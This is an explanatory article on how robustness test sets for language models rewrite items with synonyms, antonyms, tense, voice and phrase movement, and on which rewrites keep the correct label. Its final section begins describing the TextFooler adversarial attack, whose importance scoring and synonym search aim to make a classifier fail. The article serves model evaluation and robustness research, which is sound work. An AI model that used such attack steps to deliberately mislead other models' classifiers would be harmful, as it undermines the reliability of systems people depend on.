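# Lexical and syntactic transformations in robustness test sets for language models, and which of them preserve meaning

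## Test sets, labels and three senses of keeping the meaning

A language model is a program that reads and produces text, and researchers measure its abilities with test sets. A test set is a collection of items, such as questions or pairs of sentences, each with a label, the correct answer. A model's accuracy is the share of items it answers correctly. To build a robustness test set, researchers rewrite the items of an existing test set and check whether the model's answers change when they should and otherwise stay the same. Each rewrite applies a transformation, a fixed operation that turns one sentence into another. Lexical transformations replace words, for example with synonyms or antonyms. Syntactic transformations alter the grammar by changing the tense, converting between active and passive, or moving a prepositional phrase (a preposition with its object, such as "at noon").

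### Why researchers rewrite test items

A model can score well because of how the test items are worded rather than because it has the ability being tested. Training is one cause. *Line Goes Up?* (2025), a critique of language-model benchmarks, points out that a model may have memorised test items. Even if it hasn't, it can learn a benchmark's statistical regularities from example problems, which raises its score without improving its general reasoning.

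The habits of the people who wrote the items can do the same. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) cites an example from SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur there in pairs whose first sentence entails the second, but they often occur in pairs whose sentences contradict each other. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever a pair contains "cat" will therefore gain points, even though the word has nothing to do with entailment. The test will not expose this, because training and test items usually come from a random split of one collection, so both reflect the same writers' habits.

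Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, warn against mistaking "lucky surface wording" for competence. Their test has 136 families of easy questions, each with a seed question and three close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, those five models' average score fell to 85.8%. Wording accounts for only part of the fall, because one wrong answer on a repeat of the identical question also fails the family. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a single perturbation to the prompts changed the ranking of six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in 63% of cases.

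### When a label survives a rewrite

Write *x* for a test item, y(*x*) for its correct answer, and T for a transformation, so that T(*x*) is the rewritten item. T is label-preserving for a task if, for every item *x* to which it applies,

y(T(*x*)) = y(*x*).

The words "for a task" matter because the same rewrite of a sentence can keep the correct answer to one question and change the answer to another. Where the equation fails, the test needs a label rule, which derives the new correct answer from the old one and the transformation, for example by changing "positive" to "negative". Sometimes no rule works and a person has to label each rewritten item, as with the variants of Kelly and colleagues, which keep the logic of the seed question but not necessarily its answer.

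y(T(*x*)) is the answer that is in fact correct for the rewritten item, and this need not be the answer that the makers of the test copied over from the original. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had a language model rewrite questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with synonyms. One question concerns Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the right option is "Hierarchy of needs". In the rewritten version that option reads "Ladder of necessities". The answer key still points to it, and a psychology student would probably still choose it. But "hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory, and "ladder of necessities" is not. A model that misses the new version may have lost a technical term, which is a different failing from being thrown by a harmless change of words.

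A useful check, from *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026), is whether a reader who never saw the original would reach the same answer from the rewritten version alone. By that standard, "30 minutes" can become "half an hour", but "8 days" cannot become "72 hours". Thakur and colleagues used a language model to do the checking and did not measure how well its results agree with human judgement.

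*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) states the ideal for the model under test as f(*x*) = f(T(*x*)) whenever T keeps the meaning, where f(*x*) is the model's answer to *x*. Unlike the equation for y, which describes the task, this one describes the model. A changed answer is evidence against the model only if the correct answer has stayed the same.

### Truth conditions, label and emphasis

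A rewrite can "keep the meaning" in three senses. It can keep the truth conditions, so that the original and the rewrite are true in exactly the same situations. It can leave the task label correct. Or it can keep the emphasis and tone, which include what the sentence presents as its topic or as new information, and the attitude it conveys.

In *Begriffsschrift* (1879), the logician Gottlob Frege separated truth conditions from emphasis. He compared "The Greeks defeated the Persians at Plataea" with "The Persians were defeated by the Greeks at Plataea". Combined with the same further premises, the two sentences lead to the same conclusions. Frege called the content they share the conceptual content. He granted that one might detect a slight difference in meaning, which he attributed to the speaker's wish to direct the listener's attention through the choice of subject. Frege could ignore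 emphasis because he wanted a notation for proofs, but someone building a test set can do so only if the task allows it.

A sentence's truth conditions and its label often do not change together. If the task is to identify style, and voice counts as style, as it does in the sentence-rewriting benchmark StylePTB, turning an active sentence into a passive one keeps the truth conditions but changes the label. Rewriting "The bank raised its rates" as "The bank will raise its rates" changes the truth conditions, but a classifier that sorts news by topic should still file the sentence under finance. Keeping the emphasis does not guarantee the same truth conditions either. "The bank lowered its rates" has the same topic, word order and neutral tone as "The bank raised its rates", but it reports the opposite.

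A paraphrase can also lose a text's tone while keeping most of its claim. Bianchi, Nozza and Hovy (2022), in *Language Invariant Properties in Natural Language Processing*, define a property p of a text *a* as invariant under a transformation t if p(*a*) = p(t(*a*)) for every text. This is the same equation as the one for labels, with any property in place of the correct answer, and they list meaning, topic, sentiment, the speaker's demographic traits and logical entailment as separate properties. In one experiment they ran an automatic paraphraser over English tweets from a hate-speech dataset, and a classifier marked far fewer of the paraphrases as hateful than of the originals. One tweet had called Indians "savage"; the paraphraser dropped the adjective and kept the remark about their reputation. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the classifier had marked too many of the original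 tweets as hateful and the result also depends on the particular paraphraser. Still, the example shows that a hate-speech label should not be carried over to a paraphrase without a check.

### One sentence, five transformations

A task that depends closely on truth conditions is natural language inference (NLI). The model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the label is "neutral". Take as the premise a plain sentence:

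The guard closed the large gate at noon.

The premise entails "Someone closed a gate" and contradicts "The large gate stayed open all day". It is neutral towards "The guard was tired", which may or may not be true. These labels depend on what a person would normally infer from the premise, which is a looser standard than logical proof.

The table shows this sentence after each of the five transformations. In the last column, the original sentence is the premise and the rewritten sentence is the hypothesis.

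| Transformation | Rewritten sentence | Truth conditions | Emphasis | NLI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | The guard shut the large gate at noon. | Same | Same | Entailment |
| Antonym replacement | The guard opened the large gate at noon. | Different | Same | Contradiction |
| Tense change | The guard will close the large gate at noon. | Different | Same | Neutral |
| Active to passive | The large gate was closed by the guard at noon. | Same | The gate is now the topic | Entailment |
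| Movement of the prepositional phrase | At noon the guard closed the large gate. | Same | The time comes first | Entailment |

The contradiction in the antonym row depends on the convention, which people who label NLI items usually follow, that the two sentences describe the same event. Without it, both sentences could be true, because a guard could close a gate at noon and open it again within the minute.

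Which transformations preserve the label depends on the task. If the task is to name the topic, all five do. If it is to answer "When did the guard close the gate?" from the sentence, the answer is still "at noon" after the synonym replacement, the passive conversion and the moved phrase. After the antonym replacement the sentence no longer reports a closing, and after the tense change the closing has not yet happened, so neither sentence answers the question. If the task is to tell active sentences from passive ones, only the passive conversion changes the label. The example is deliberately easy, and several entries in the table will not hold for harder sentences.

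### Tests where the answer stays and tests where it changes

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool that borrows from software engineering to test language systems. Its invariance tests apply a label-preserving change to the input and require the prediction to stay the same. One such test for sentiment analysis, which sorts texts into positive, negative and neutral, replaces a place name in a tweet to an airline, such as "Cuba" with "Canada". In November 2019, this changed the predictions of Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's commercial sentiment services in 7.0%, 20.8% and 14.8% of test cases, respectively.

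A directional expectation test applies a change that should move the prediction in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its predicted sentiment more positive. Google's service failed tests of this kind 34.6% of the time. The expectation can also be a definite label. If "Turkey" replaces "England" in only one of two duplicate questions about the population of England, the model should label the pair as not duplicates. Both types of test work on unlabelled texts because they compare two predictions and don't require the right answer for either.

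CheckList also contains small hand-built items with known labels, and some of these show that switching between active and passive does not by itself determine whether a question keeps its meaning. "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" ask the same thing, but "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" do not, because the second question reverses who supports whom.

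Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which experts on a dataset make small edits by hand to existing test items, typically to change the label. In an item about the order of events, changing "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" to "before she was picked as a NASA astronaut" reverses the order. Because the edit is small, most accidental features of the original wording remain, and a model that relies on them will tend to repeat its old answer, which is now wrong.

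Gardner and colleagues built such sets for ten datasets. On film reviews, the 2018 model BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test to 84.2% on the contrast set. People scored 94.3% on the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edited reviews were not simply harder for everyone. On DROP, which requires reasoning over numbers in a passage, the score of a system built on BERT fell from 79.9 to 54.2.

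A test set needs both edits that preserve the label and edits that change it. A model that answers "positive" to every text passes every invariance test on sentiment, but label-changing edits expose the fault. Label-preserving edits are needed to detect a model that switches between two possible answers at the slightest edit, since it can score well on label-changing items.

Items whose label changes are harder to generate automatically than items whose label stays the same. Gardner and colleagues thought automatic word replacement and paraphrasing could produce some of the easier cases, but they doubted that rules could reliably change an item's label, since this usually requires a model that can already do the task. Antonym replacement with a label rule attempts to make such changes, so it depends on the rule giving the right label for each sentence.

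### Accuracy drop and consistency

The accuracy drop is the model's accuracy on the original items minus its accuracy on the rewritten ones. Consistency is the share of items on which the model gives the same answer before and after. It is a sensible measure only for label-preserving transformations, where the answer ought to stay, and it takes no account of correctness: a model that is wrong in the same way twice is perfectly consistent. (The "contrast consistency" of Gardner and colleagues is a different measure, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right.)

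Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. After a label-preserving rewrite it gets 9 of those 80 wrong, and it gets 9 of the other 20 right. Its accuracy is 80% both times and the accuracy drop is zero, yet 18 answers have changed. In general, if a share *b* of all items goes from right to wrong and a share *h* goes from wrong to right, then

accuracy drop = *b* − *h*, and consistency ≤ 1 − (*b* + *h*).

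When there are only two possible answers, consistency equals 1 − (*b* + *h*). With more than two, it can be lower, because the model may also switch from one wrong answer to another.

This cancelling happens in practice. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) uses the term "flips" for answers that change between a model and its compressed version, a copy that takes less memory, while overall accuracy barely moves. A later audit, *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), compared two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B (2024) on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems. Their accuracies were 74.28% and 73.70%, a gap of only 0.58 percentage points, although 9.12% of the items went from right to wrong and 8.54% from wrong to right. These comparisons changed the model rather than the questions, but gains and losses cancel in the same way when the questions change.

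Faghih and colleagues found this pattern with rewritten questions. They compared each model's result on the original wording with its most frequent result across paraphrases. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, LLaMA-3 8B, a 2024 model, had an accuracy of 28.8% by both measures, yet the two results differed on 17.17% of the questions. Qwen-3 1.7B, from 2025, had an accuracy of 16.9% by both measures, and its results differed on 23.12% of the questions. A result could also be "not attempted", so some of these mismatches are changes between a wrong answer and no answer, which don't affect accuracy.

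Having many rewrites of each item also makes it possible to measure how far a score could swing. Thakur and colleagues count a problem towards the worst case only if the model solves the original and every rewrite, and towards the best case if it solves at least one version. Phi-4, a 2024 model from Microsoft, scored 93.4% on the original wording of 500 grade-school mathematics problems, with a worst case of 38.2% and a best case of 99.2%. So 55.2% of the problems went from right to wrong under at least one rewrite, and 5.8% went from wrong to right. The worst case is a severe measure because a single miss counts against the model, and problems had about twenty rewrites each on average across the study's benchmarks. Adding rewrites can lower the figure but never raise it. The worst case therefore doesn't measure consistency under a single transformation, such as a passive conversion, which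 may be far higher.

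## How the transformations are classified

Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *StylePTB*, brought all five transformations together in one dataset. They built it for style transfer rather than robustness testing. Style transfer means rewriting a text in another style while keeping its core meaning, and earlier datasets for it mostly covered broad changes, such as making a text more formal. Lyu and colleagues wanted to cover the small edits that make up such changes. They took 50 rewrites from a formality dataset and 50 from a dataset of Yelp reviews, and tried to reproduce them by combining their edits with corrections to capitalization and spelling. They reproduced 72% of the formality rewrites and 82% of the Yelp ones.

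### The 21 transfers of StylePTB

StylePTB divides its 21 transformations, which it calls transfers, into four groups: lexical, syntactic, semantic and thematic. The five operations fall in the lexical and syntactic groups, which contain 44,781 of the 59,767 sentence pairs, each made up of an original sentence and its rewrite.

| Group | Transfer | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Noun synonym | 5,948 |
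| Lexical | Noun antonym | 2,227 |
| Lexical | Verb synonym | 2,574 |
| Lexical | Verb antonym | 1,284 |
| Lexical | Adjective synonym | 434 |
| Lexical | Adjective antonym | 1,146 |
| Lexical | Most frequent synonym | 4,722 |
| Lexical | Least frequent synonym | 7,112 |
| Syntactic | To future tense | 7,272 |
| Syntactic | To present tense | 4,365 |
| Syntactic | To past tense | 4,422 |
| Syntactic | Active to passive, and the reverse | 2,808 |
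| Syntactic | Prepositional phrase from front to back, and the reverse | 467 |

The semantic transfers add information or remove it by deleting adjectives and adverbs, prepositional phrases or whole subordinate statements. The thematic transfers shift the emphasis to a chosen verb or adjective, as when "the hot meat is on the table" becomes "the meat on the table is hot".

Lyu and colleagues define syntactic transfers as changes to grammatical structure that leave the content alone. Tense changes make up 16,059 of the 19,334 syntactic pairs, but they don't fit this definition because they alter the truth conditions. The other groups are imprecise too. Passives and fronted phrases change the emphasis, which would qualify them as thematic, and the lexical group includes both synonyms and antonyms. The grouping depends on which part of a sentence an edit changes, regardless of whether the meaning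 stays the same.

The size of an edit is also a poor guide to whether it preserves meaning. For the transfers outside the lexical group, Lyu and colleagues counted the word positions at which the original and the rewrite differ. Tense changes averaged between 2.3 and 3.3 positions, movements of a prepositional phrase 5.4 to 6.2, and changes of voice 8.1 to 8.8. Tense changes are the smallest of the three syntactic operations by this measure, but only they alter the truth conditions.

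### From treebank to sentence pairs

The sentences come from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of English text in which each sentence has a parse (an analysis of its grammatical structure). Lyu and colleagues started with 43,948 sentences and dropped those that were incomplete, shorter than 5 words or longer than 12. This left 7,719, about 18%. Rules that work on such short sentences may well fail on longer ones with several clauses. The sentences also lack punctuation, and "won't" appears as two words, "wo n't".

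Python scripts produced 18 of the 21 transfers. For the lexical ones, a script looks up a word in WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms by sense and links antonyms, and replaces it with a synonym or antonym. For the syntactic ones, a script finds the relevant part of the parse tree, moves or changes it, and produces the new sentence from the edited tree. Changing the tense also requires a new verb form, so the scripts use a lemmatizer, which reduces a word to its dictionary form ("urged" to "urge"). Adding information and shifting emphasis proved too hard to automate, so Lyu and colleagues paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rewrite those sentences.

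A script can transform only sentences that contain the structure it changes, which explains much of the variation in the number of pairs per transformation. Almost any sentence has a verb that can be put into the future tense, but a prepositional phrase can be moved only if it is at the beginning or end of the sentence. The script that removes prepositional phrases produced 4,767 pairs, ten times as many as the one that moves them. Passive sentences to make active and sentences with a final prepositional phrase to move forward were especially scarce, so Lyu and colleagues added pairs made in the opposite direction, with the original and rewrite swapped. The original in a swapped pair is therefore a script's output.

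The pairs have no labels for tasks such as sentiment analysis or NLI, so a tester would have to apply the operations to a labelled test set. Lyu and colleagues have published the scripts that perform them. Most test sets lack hand-checked parses, so the tester also needs an automatic parser, whose mistakes can end up in the rewritten items.

### Chaining transformations

StylePTB also includes 35,887 pairs that combine several transfers. To combine tense with voice, the scripts first make an active and a passive version of a sentence from its parse and then change the tense of each. In the two-digit code that records these steps, the first digit stands for tense (1 for future, 2 for past, 3 for present) and the second for voice (1 for active to passive, 2 for passive to active), with 0 for no change. With the code "1 1", the guard's sentence becomes "The large gate will be closed by the guard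 at noon". This code applies to 2,647 pairs, but only 656 pairs combine the past tense with a change to the passive.

A sentence rewritten by a person has no parse, so the scripts cannot edit it further. Lyu and colleagues therefore used scripts to edit the original sentence instead. For example, a worker adds information to a passive sentence A to produce C, and a script turns A into an active sentence B. The pair from B to C then combines a change from active to passive with added information.

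For a robustness test, the useful fact about chains is that label preservation carries over. If T₁ and T₂ both preserve the label for a task, and T₂ still does so on the sentences that T₁ produces, then

y(T₂(T₁(*x*))) = y(T₁(*x*)) = y(*x*).

If either step changes the label, the chain needs a label rule. With the guard's original sentence as the premise, the future passive is labeled "neutral", like the future active, because only the change of tense affects the label. Errors in one step also carry over to the next. One chained pair in StylePTB starts from "NUM % was risen by sales to NUM billion from NUM billion", where NUM stands for a number. A script evidently took the percentage in "sales rose NUM %" for the object of the verb and made it the subject of a passive.

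### Three robustness toolkits

Toolkits for robustness testing must account for labels, which StylePTB did not have to do. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) offers 20 general transformations and 60 task-specific ones, sorted by branch of linguistics. Tense, contractions and typing errors come under morphology, the study of word forms. Synonyms and antonyms come under "paradigmatic relations", which hold between words that can fill the same slot in a sentence. Other groups cover syntax, pragmatics (how context affects meaning) and how models process text.

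Gui and colleagues also recommend particular operations for particular tasks, such as antonym replacement for dependency parsing (working out which words depend grammatically on which), part-of-speech tagging and the recognition of names. Replacing "closed" with "opened" changes a sentence's meaning but leaves the labels for these tasks correct, because both words are past-tense verbs with the same place in the sentence.

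In *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification*, Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues (2022) classify transformations by their effect on the label. They call a transformation *invariant* for a task if it preserves the label, and *sibylvariant* if it changes the label by a rule the tester knows in advance. The name comes from the sibyls, the oracles of ancient Greece. Replacing "love" with "hate" in "I love pizza" reverses the sentiment but keeps the topic, so they mark antonym replacement as sibylvariant for sentiment and invariant for topic.

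These marks apply to a whole operation, even though its effect on the label can vary from sentence to sentence. If a neutral review says that a film opens in a large house, changing "large" to "small" doesn't alter its sentiment. An experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues gives some reason to worry about this. They trained models on ten examples per class plus transformed copies, and antonym replacement lowered average accuracy by 2.82%, the second-largest drop of any transformation. Wrong labels on the copies could be the cause, but there may be others, since synonym replacement, which is marked as invariant for both tasks, also lowered accuracy by 1.26%.

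*NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) uses tags rather than a single hierarchy to classify its 117 transformations, which researchers contributed as code. One tag gives the linguistic level and another the effect on meaning, with values such as "always preserved", "possibly changed" and "always changed". The code handles labels separately, and a transformation that changes the label must take the old label as an input so that it can return the new one. According to the later journal version, each submission had at least two reviewers, who rejected submissions that changed labels without tracking the change.

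### The five operations in each scheme

| Operation | StylePTB | TextFlint | Sibylvariant | NL-Augmenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | Lexical | Paradigmatic relation; keeps the meaning | Invariant for sentiment and topic | Entry of its own, using WordNet |
| Antonym replacement | Lexical | Paradigmatic relation; changes the meaning but keeps the syntax | Sibylvariant for sentiment, invariant for topic | Two English entries, one for adjectives only |
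| Tense change | Syntactic; content supposedly unaffected | Morphology; mostly keeps the meaning | Probably invariant for sentiment, invariant for topic | Entry of its own |
| Active-passive conversion | Syntactic | No entry | Invariant for sentiment and topic | No entry of its own |
| Movement of a prepositional phrase | Syntactic | No entry | No entry | Part of a broader operation; described as preserving meaning |

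Harel-Canada and colleagues list tense and voice as possible additions but did not implement them. The broader operation in NL-Augmenter exchanges phrases according to their role, such as time or place. It turns "Alex left for Delhi with his wife at 5 pm" into "Alex left for Delhi at 5 pm with his wife", reordering phrases at the end of the sentence, whereas StylePTB moves them between the end and the front. NL-Augmenter also has an operation that exchanges subject and object. It is easy to confuse with a passive conversion, but it reverses who did what to whom.

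The schemes classify synonyms and antonyms fairly consistently but differ on tense, and Gui and colleagues are inconsistent about it within their own paper. They describe the tense operation as "maintaining the semantic meaning to a large extent" and illustrate it by changing "He is studying NLP" to "He has studied NLP". But the first sentence can be true of a student who has just begun his first lesson, when the second would be odd to say. Later, in discussing human ratings of the rewrites, Gui and colleagues group tense changes with spelling errors as edits that "actively add wrong information".

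Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Harel-Canada and colleagues consider only sentiment and topic, both of which tolerate most changes of tense. For sentiment, they add an asterisk to show that the label could change but probably stays the same. "It was a good restaurant", for example, can suggest that the restaurant is no longer good. "Invariant" would be the wrong mark for NLI, which they don't include, because the time of an event often decides the answer.

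### Do meaning tags predict score drops?

Dhole and colleagues found that transformations that keep the meaning lowered models' scores the most, though one might expect them to do the least damage. They tested four fine-tuned models of the BERT and RoBERTa families, which date from 2018 and 2019, on original and transformed items. The table gives the average drops in percentage points for the two largest groups of meaning tags, along with the share of sentences that the transformations altered.

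| Task and model | Drop, "always preserved" | Sentences altered | Drop, "possibly changed" | Sentences altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short sentences, RoBERTa-base | 9.77 | 65% | 5.45 | 78% |
| Duplicate questions, BERT-base | 7.36 | 63% | 5.15 | 73% |
| NLI, RoBERTa-large | 11.23 | 61% | 4.76 | 75% |
| Sentiment of film reviews, RoBERTa-base | 9.89 | 72% | 1.50 | 87% |

The result may be due to reduced readability. It cannot be due to the number of altered sentences, because the meaning-preserving transformations altered fewer of them. NL-Augmenter includes ciphers and swaps of look-alike characters, which people can still read but which produce strings a model has rarely seen. One transformation that replaces letters with similar-looking ones cut accuracy on natural language inference (NLI) from 91% to 47%. Transformations tagged as always impairing readability, three or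 four per task, caused average drops of 17 to 40 points, compared with 2 to 6 points for those tagged as always preserving it.

Dhole and colleagues do not report how many of the hard-to-read transformations also carry the "always preserved" tag. If all of them do, excluding them would change the average drops in the "always preserved" group to about 6.3, 5.2, 7.2 and 1.9 points, in the order of the table. The gap to the "possibly changed" group would then almost disappear on duplicate questions, shrink to less than a point on both sentiment tasks, and remain at about 2.5 points on NLI.

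Contributors assigned many of the tags by hand, and Dhole and colleagues suggest that inconsistent tagging could also explain the surprising result. For one transformation outside these two groups, the reported scores show a 94-point drop on short-sentence sentiment even though none of the sentences were altered, which must be an error.

Dhole and colleagues also raise the possibility that models rely more on surface forms associated with a label than on meaning. Such a model would keep its old answer when a small edit reverses the sense of a sentence. If the answer key also keeps the old label, the test counts the wrong answer as correct, and the score barely drops.

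## Replacing words with synonyms

Two words are synonyms in a sentence if swapping one for the other leaves the sentence's truth conditions unchanged. Few pairs of words are interchangeable in every sentence. For example, "large" can replace "big" in "the big gate" but not in "my big sister", where "big" means "older".

S[*w*] is a sentence that contains the word *w*, and S[*v*] is the same sentence with *v* in its place. The words *w* and *v* are synonyms in S if each sentence entails the other. If the words are only close, at least one of these entailments fails. A near-synonym differs slightly in meaning, for example in degree. A hypernym is a more general word, and related words occur in the same texts but describe different things. The table shows one substitution of each kind in "The guard closed the large gate at noon".

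| Relation | Replacement | Original entails rewrite | Rewrite entails original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "closed" → "shut" | Yes | Yes |
| Near-synonym | "large" → "huge" | No | Yes |
| Hypernym | "guard" → "person" | Yes | No |
| Related word | "guard" → "prisoner" | No | No |

Replacing a word with a hypernym can keep a sentence true but lose information. If "person" replaces "guard" in a premise, the premise no longer entails "A guard closed a gate". Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "No person closed the gate" entails "No guard closed the gate", but not the other way round.

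The safest synonyms are probably British and American words for the same thing, such as "doughnut" and "donut". *The paradox of the compositionality of natural language* (2021) uses such pairs to test whether translation systems treat synonyms consistently. Most words have no such counterpart, so larger test sets need an automatic way to find substitutes.

### Four ways to find a substitute

StylePTB's synonym pairs come from **WordNet lookup**. A script takes candidates from the synonym sets for the word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on), picks one by a fixed rule and adjusts its ending. A simple script can't determine which of the word's senses the sentence uses.

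Lyu and colleagues give examples from StylePTB that include several errors of this kind. "Long-range revenue estimates were unreliable" becomes "long-range revenue judges were unreliable". The verb "estimate" can mean "judge", but here "estimates" is a noun, and the new sentence seems to be about people. In a sentence about a bank that underwrites a securities offering, "offering" becomes "oblation", which is a gift to a god. "The shift wo n't affect operations" becomes "The displacement wo n't affect operations", as if something had physically moved. "Similar bans" becomes "alike bans", which keeps the meaning but is ungrammatical because "alike" cannot come before a noun.

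The rule for picking a synonym can make a poor substitution more likely. "Judges" comes from the transfer that picks the most frequent synonym, and "oblation" from the one that picks the least frequent. A word's frequency covers all its senses, so a common word may be frequent because of a sense unrelated to the sentence. Rare words are often archaic or specialised. Lyu and colleagues asked people to rate samples of ten automatic transfers, but did not include any of the synonym transfers.

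*Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models* (Rawal and Toneva, 2023) also takes synonyms from WordNet, but skips words of fewer than four letters and stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "when"). These exclusions help, but a synonym can still match the wrong sense of the original word. One of the paper's illustrations changes "This game is a killer" to "This game is a slayer". A moderator would probably still judge the sentence inoffensive, but its meaning has changed, because "killer" was slang for something excellent and "slayer" is not.

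**Nearest neighbours in word embeddings.** A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, learned from the company the word keeps in a large body of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between vectors **u** and **v** is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖),

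which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A script computes this value for the target word and every other word in the vocabulary, and takes the highest-scoring words as candidates.

Antonyms can also have similar word vectors, because they occur in similar contexts. People open and close the same gates, so "opened" may be as near to "closed" as "shut" is. Researchers can adjust the vectors after training, using lists of known synonyms and antonyms to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. Even then, some nearby words will be related without being synonyms. The adjustment also does not prevent replacements that match the wrong sense of a word, since each word usually has a single vector for all its senses.

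**Masked language models.** These models learn by predicting hidden words in a text. Salvatore's 2020 doctoral thesis gives the example "this place is awful quiet", where the model has to predict "awful" from the words on both sides. To generate substitutes, a script hides the target word and takes the model's most probable predictions, leaving out the original. These usually suit the grammar and the situation, which is an advantage over WordNet. But if the script hides "closed" in the guard's sentence, "opened", "painted" and "guarded" fit the gap as well as "shut" does. Nothing in the model's input favors a synonym, because the input lacks the word whose meaning the substitute should match.

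If an NLI premise and hypothesis share a word, a script can get round this problem by replacing the word in both. "A guard closed the gate" entails "Someone closed the gate", and the entailment still holds if "door" replaces "gate" in both sentences, even though their truth conditions change. *MERGE* (2025) uses masked language models to generate NLI variants that are meant to preserve the reasoning from premise to hypothesis. Models scored 4% to 20% worse on them than on the original problems.

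A tester can also ask a large language model to replace words with synonyms while keeping the meaning. The model's input includes the whole sentence, with the target word in place, so it can use the context to choose the right sense. However, it may rewrite more than the tester wanted, or change the meaning without any sign that it has.

*Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) therefore keeps a model-written version of an NLI hypothesis only if an NLI model predicts that the original and the new version entail each other. This applies the definition of synonymy above to whole sentences. *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (2024) reports that two annotators marked 99% of 100 sampled pairs made by this method as equivalent. The filter can also reveal inconsistency in a model, since a model that predicts two hypotheses are equivalent should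 give them the same label for the same premise.

### The lexical pipeline of Kostić and colleagues

Kostić and colleagues used a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Meta, to replace words with synonyms. They instructed the model to choose semantically appropriate synonyms and preserve both the meaning and any domain-specific terminology, using a separate prompt template for each benchmark. The model rewrote whole test items, so a multiple-choice question and its options changed together.

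They also required the output to follow a JSON schema, which specifies the fields that structured data must contain. One field held the rewritten text and another listed the changes, pairing each original word with its substitute. For the Maslow question from MMLU, the pairs would include "motives" and "motivations", and "survival" and "existence". This list makes an audit much quicker because a reader can scan the pairs for bad substitutions. But the schema guarantees only that there is a list, and the model writes the entries, so a careful tester would also compare the two texts directly.

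For SQuAD, a reading test in which a model must find the answer in a passage, Kostić and colleagues also instructed the rewriting model to leave the answer string in the passage unchanged. Otherwise, if "the large gate" became "the big gate", a model that correctly copied the new phrase would fail an exact-match comparison with the answer key.

MMLU had no equivalent protection for its answer options, only the general instruction about terminology, and the Maslow question shows that this was not always enough. The change from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities" was one of four:

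| Original option | Rewritten option |
|---|---|
| Homeostatic regulation | Equilibrium regulation |
| Goal-setting | Objective-establishing |
| Expectancy-value | Anticipation-benefit |
| Hierarchy of needs | Ladder of necessities |

All four original options are established terms in psychology. A student who knows them can recognise the right option and rule out the others by name. In the rewritten item, the student has to guess which term each phrase stands for. A technical term works partly like a proper name, so replacing its words with synonyms does not produce a synonym for the term.

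One item is not enough to tell how common such damage is, and Kostić and colleagues do not describe any human check of the substitutions. Some of the average 7.7-percentage-point drop in MMLU accuracy may therefore come from damaged questions. A tester could reduce this risk by listing the technical terms in each item and protecting them the same way as the SQuAD answers.

### Where true synonyms fail

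Even a substitute with the right sense can sound unnatural next to the words around it. A collocation is a combination that speakers habitually use, such as "strong tea"; "powerful tea" is understandable but odd. Rawal and Toneva's WordNet method turns "laughs out loud" into "laughs out loudly", which breaks up a fixed phrase. The label usually stays correct after such a change. But if a model's answer changes, the unnatural English may be the cause, so the test no longer measures only how the model handles synonyms.

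Synonyms can also differ in register, the level of formality or the setting that a word suggests. "An adult male is fishing" is true whenever "A man is fishing" is true, but it sounds more formal. This difference doesn't affect an NLI label, but it may change the correct answer if the task is to judge formality.

Quotation is stricter. If the guard shouted "Shut the gate!", it is false that his exact words were "Close the gate!", even though the two orders are similar. Questions about rhyme, spelling or a word's definition are also about the word itself, so replacing it with a synonym usually changes the answer.

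It is harder to tell whether a synonym preserves the meaning of a report of belief. Suppose Ana believes that her neighbour is an eye doctor but has never come across the word "ophthalmologist". Some philosophers say she also believes that her neighbour is an ophthalmologist, because the two expressions mean the same. Others disagree, because she would not accept the sentence "My neighbour is an ophthalmologist" if she heard it. A test set should not depend on this dispute, so it is best not to replace words that follow "believes that", "doubts whether" and similar phrases.

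### TextFooler

Much of the early evidence that synonyms could mislead models came from adversarial attacks, which search for the rewrite most likely to make a particular model fail. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a widely used attack that needs only the model's predictions and its confidence score for each label.

TextFooler begins by finding the words that matter most to the model. Let F_Y(X) be the model's score for label Y on text X, and let X∖*w* be the text without the word *w*. If deleting *w* leaves the prediction at Y, the importance of *w* is

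I(*w*) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖*w*).

If the deletion changes the prediction to another label, the rise in that label's score is added. After discarding stopwords, TextFooler works through the remaining words in order of importance:

1. It collects up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7, using embeddings adjusted for finding synonyms.
2. It keeps those with the same part of speech as the original.
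3. It inserts each candidate and keeps those for which the new text is similar enough to the old one, according to a separate model that turns whole sentences into vectors.
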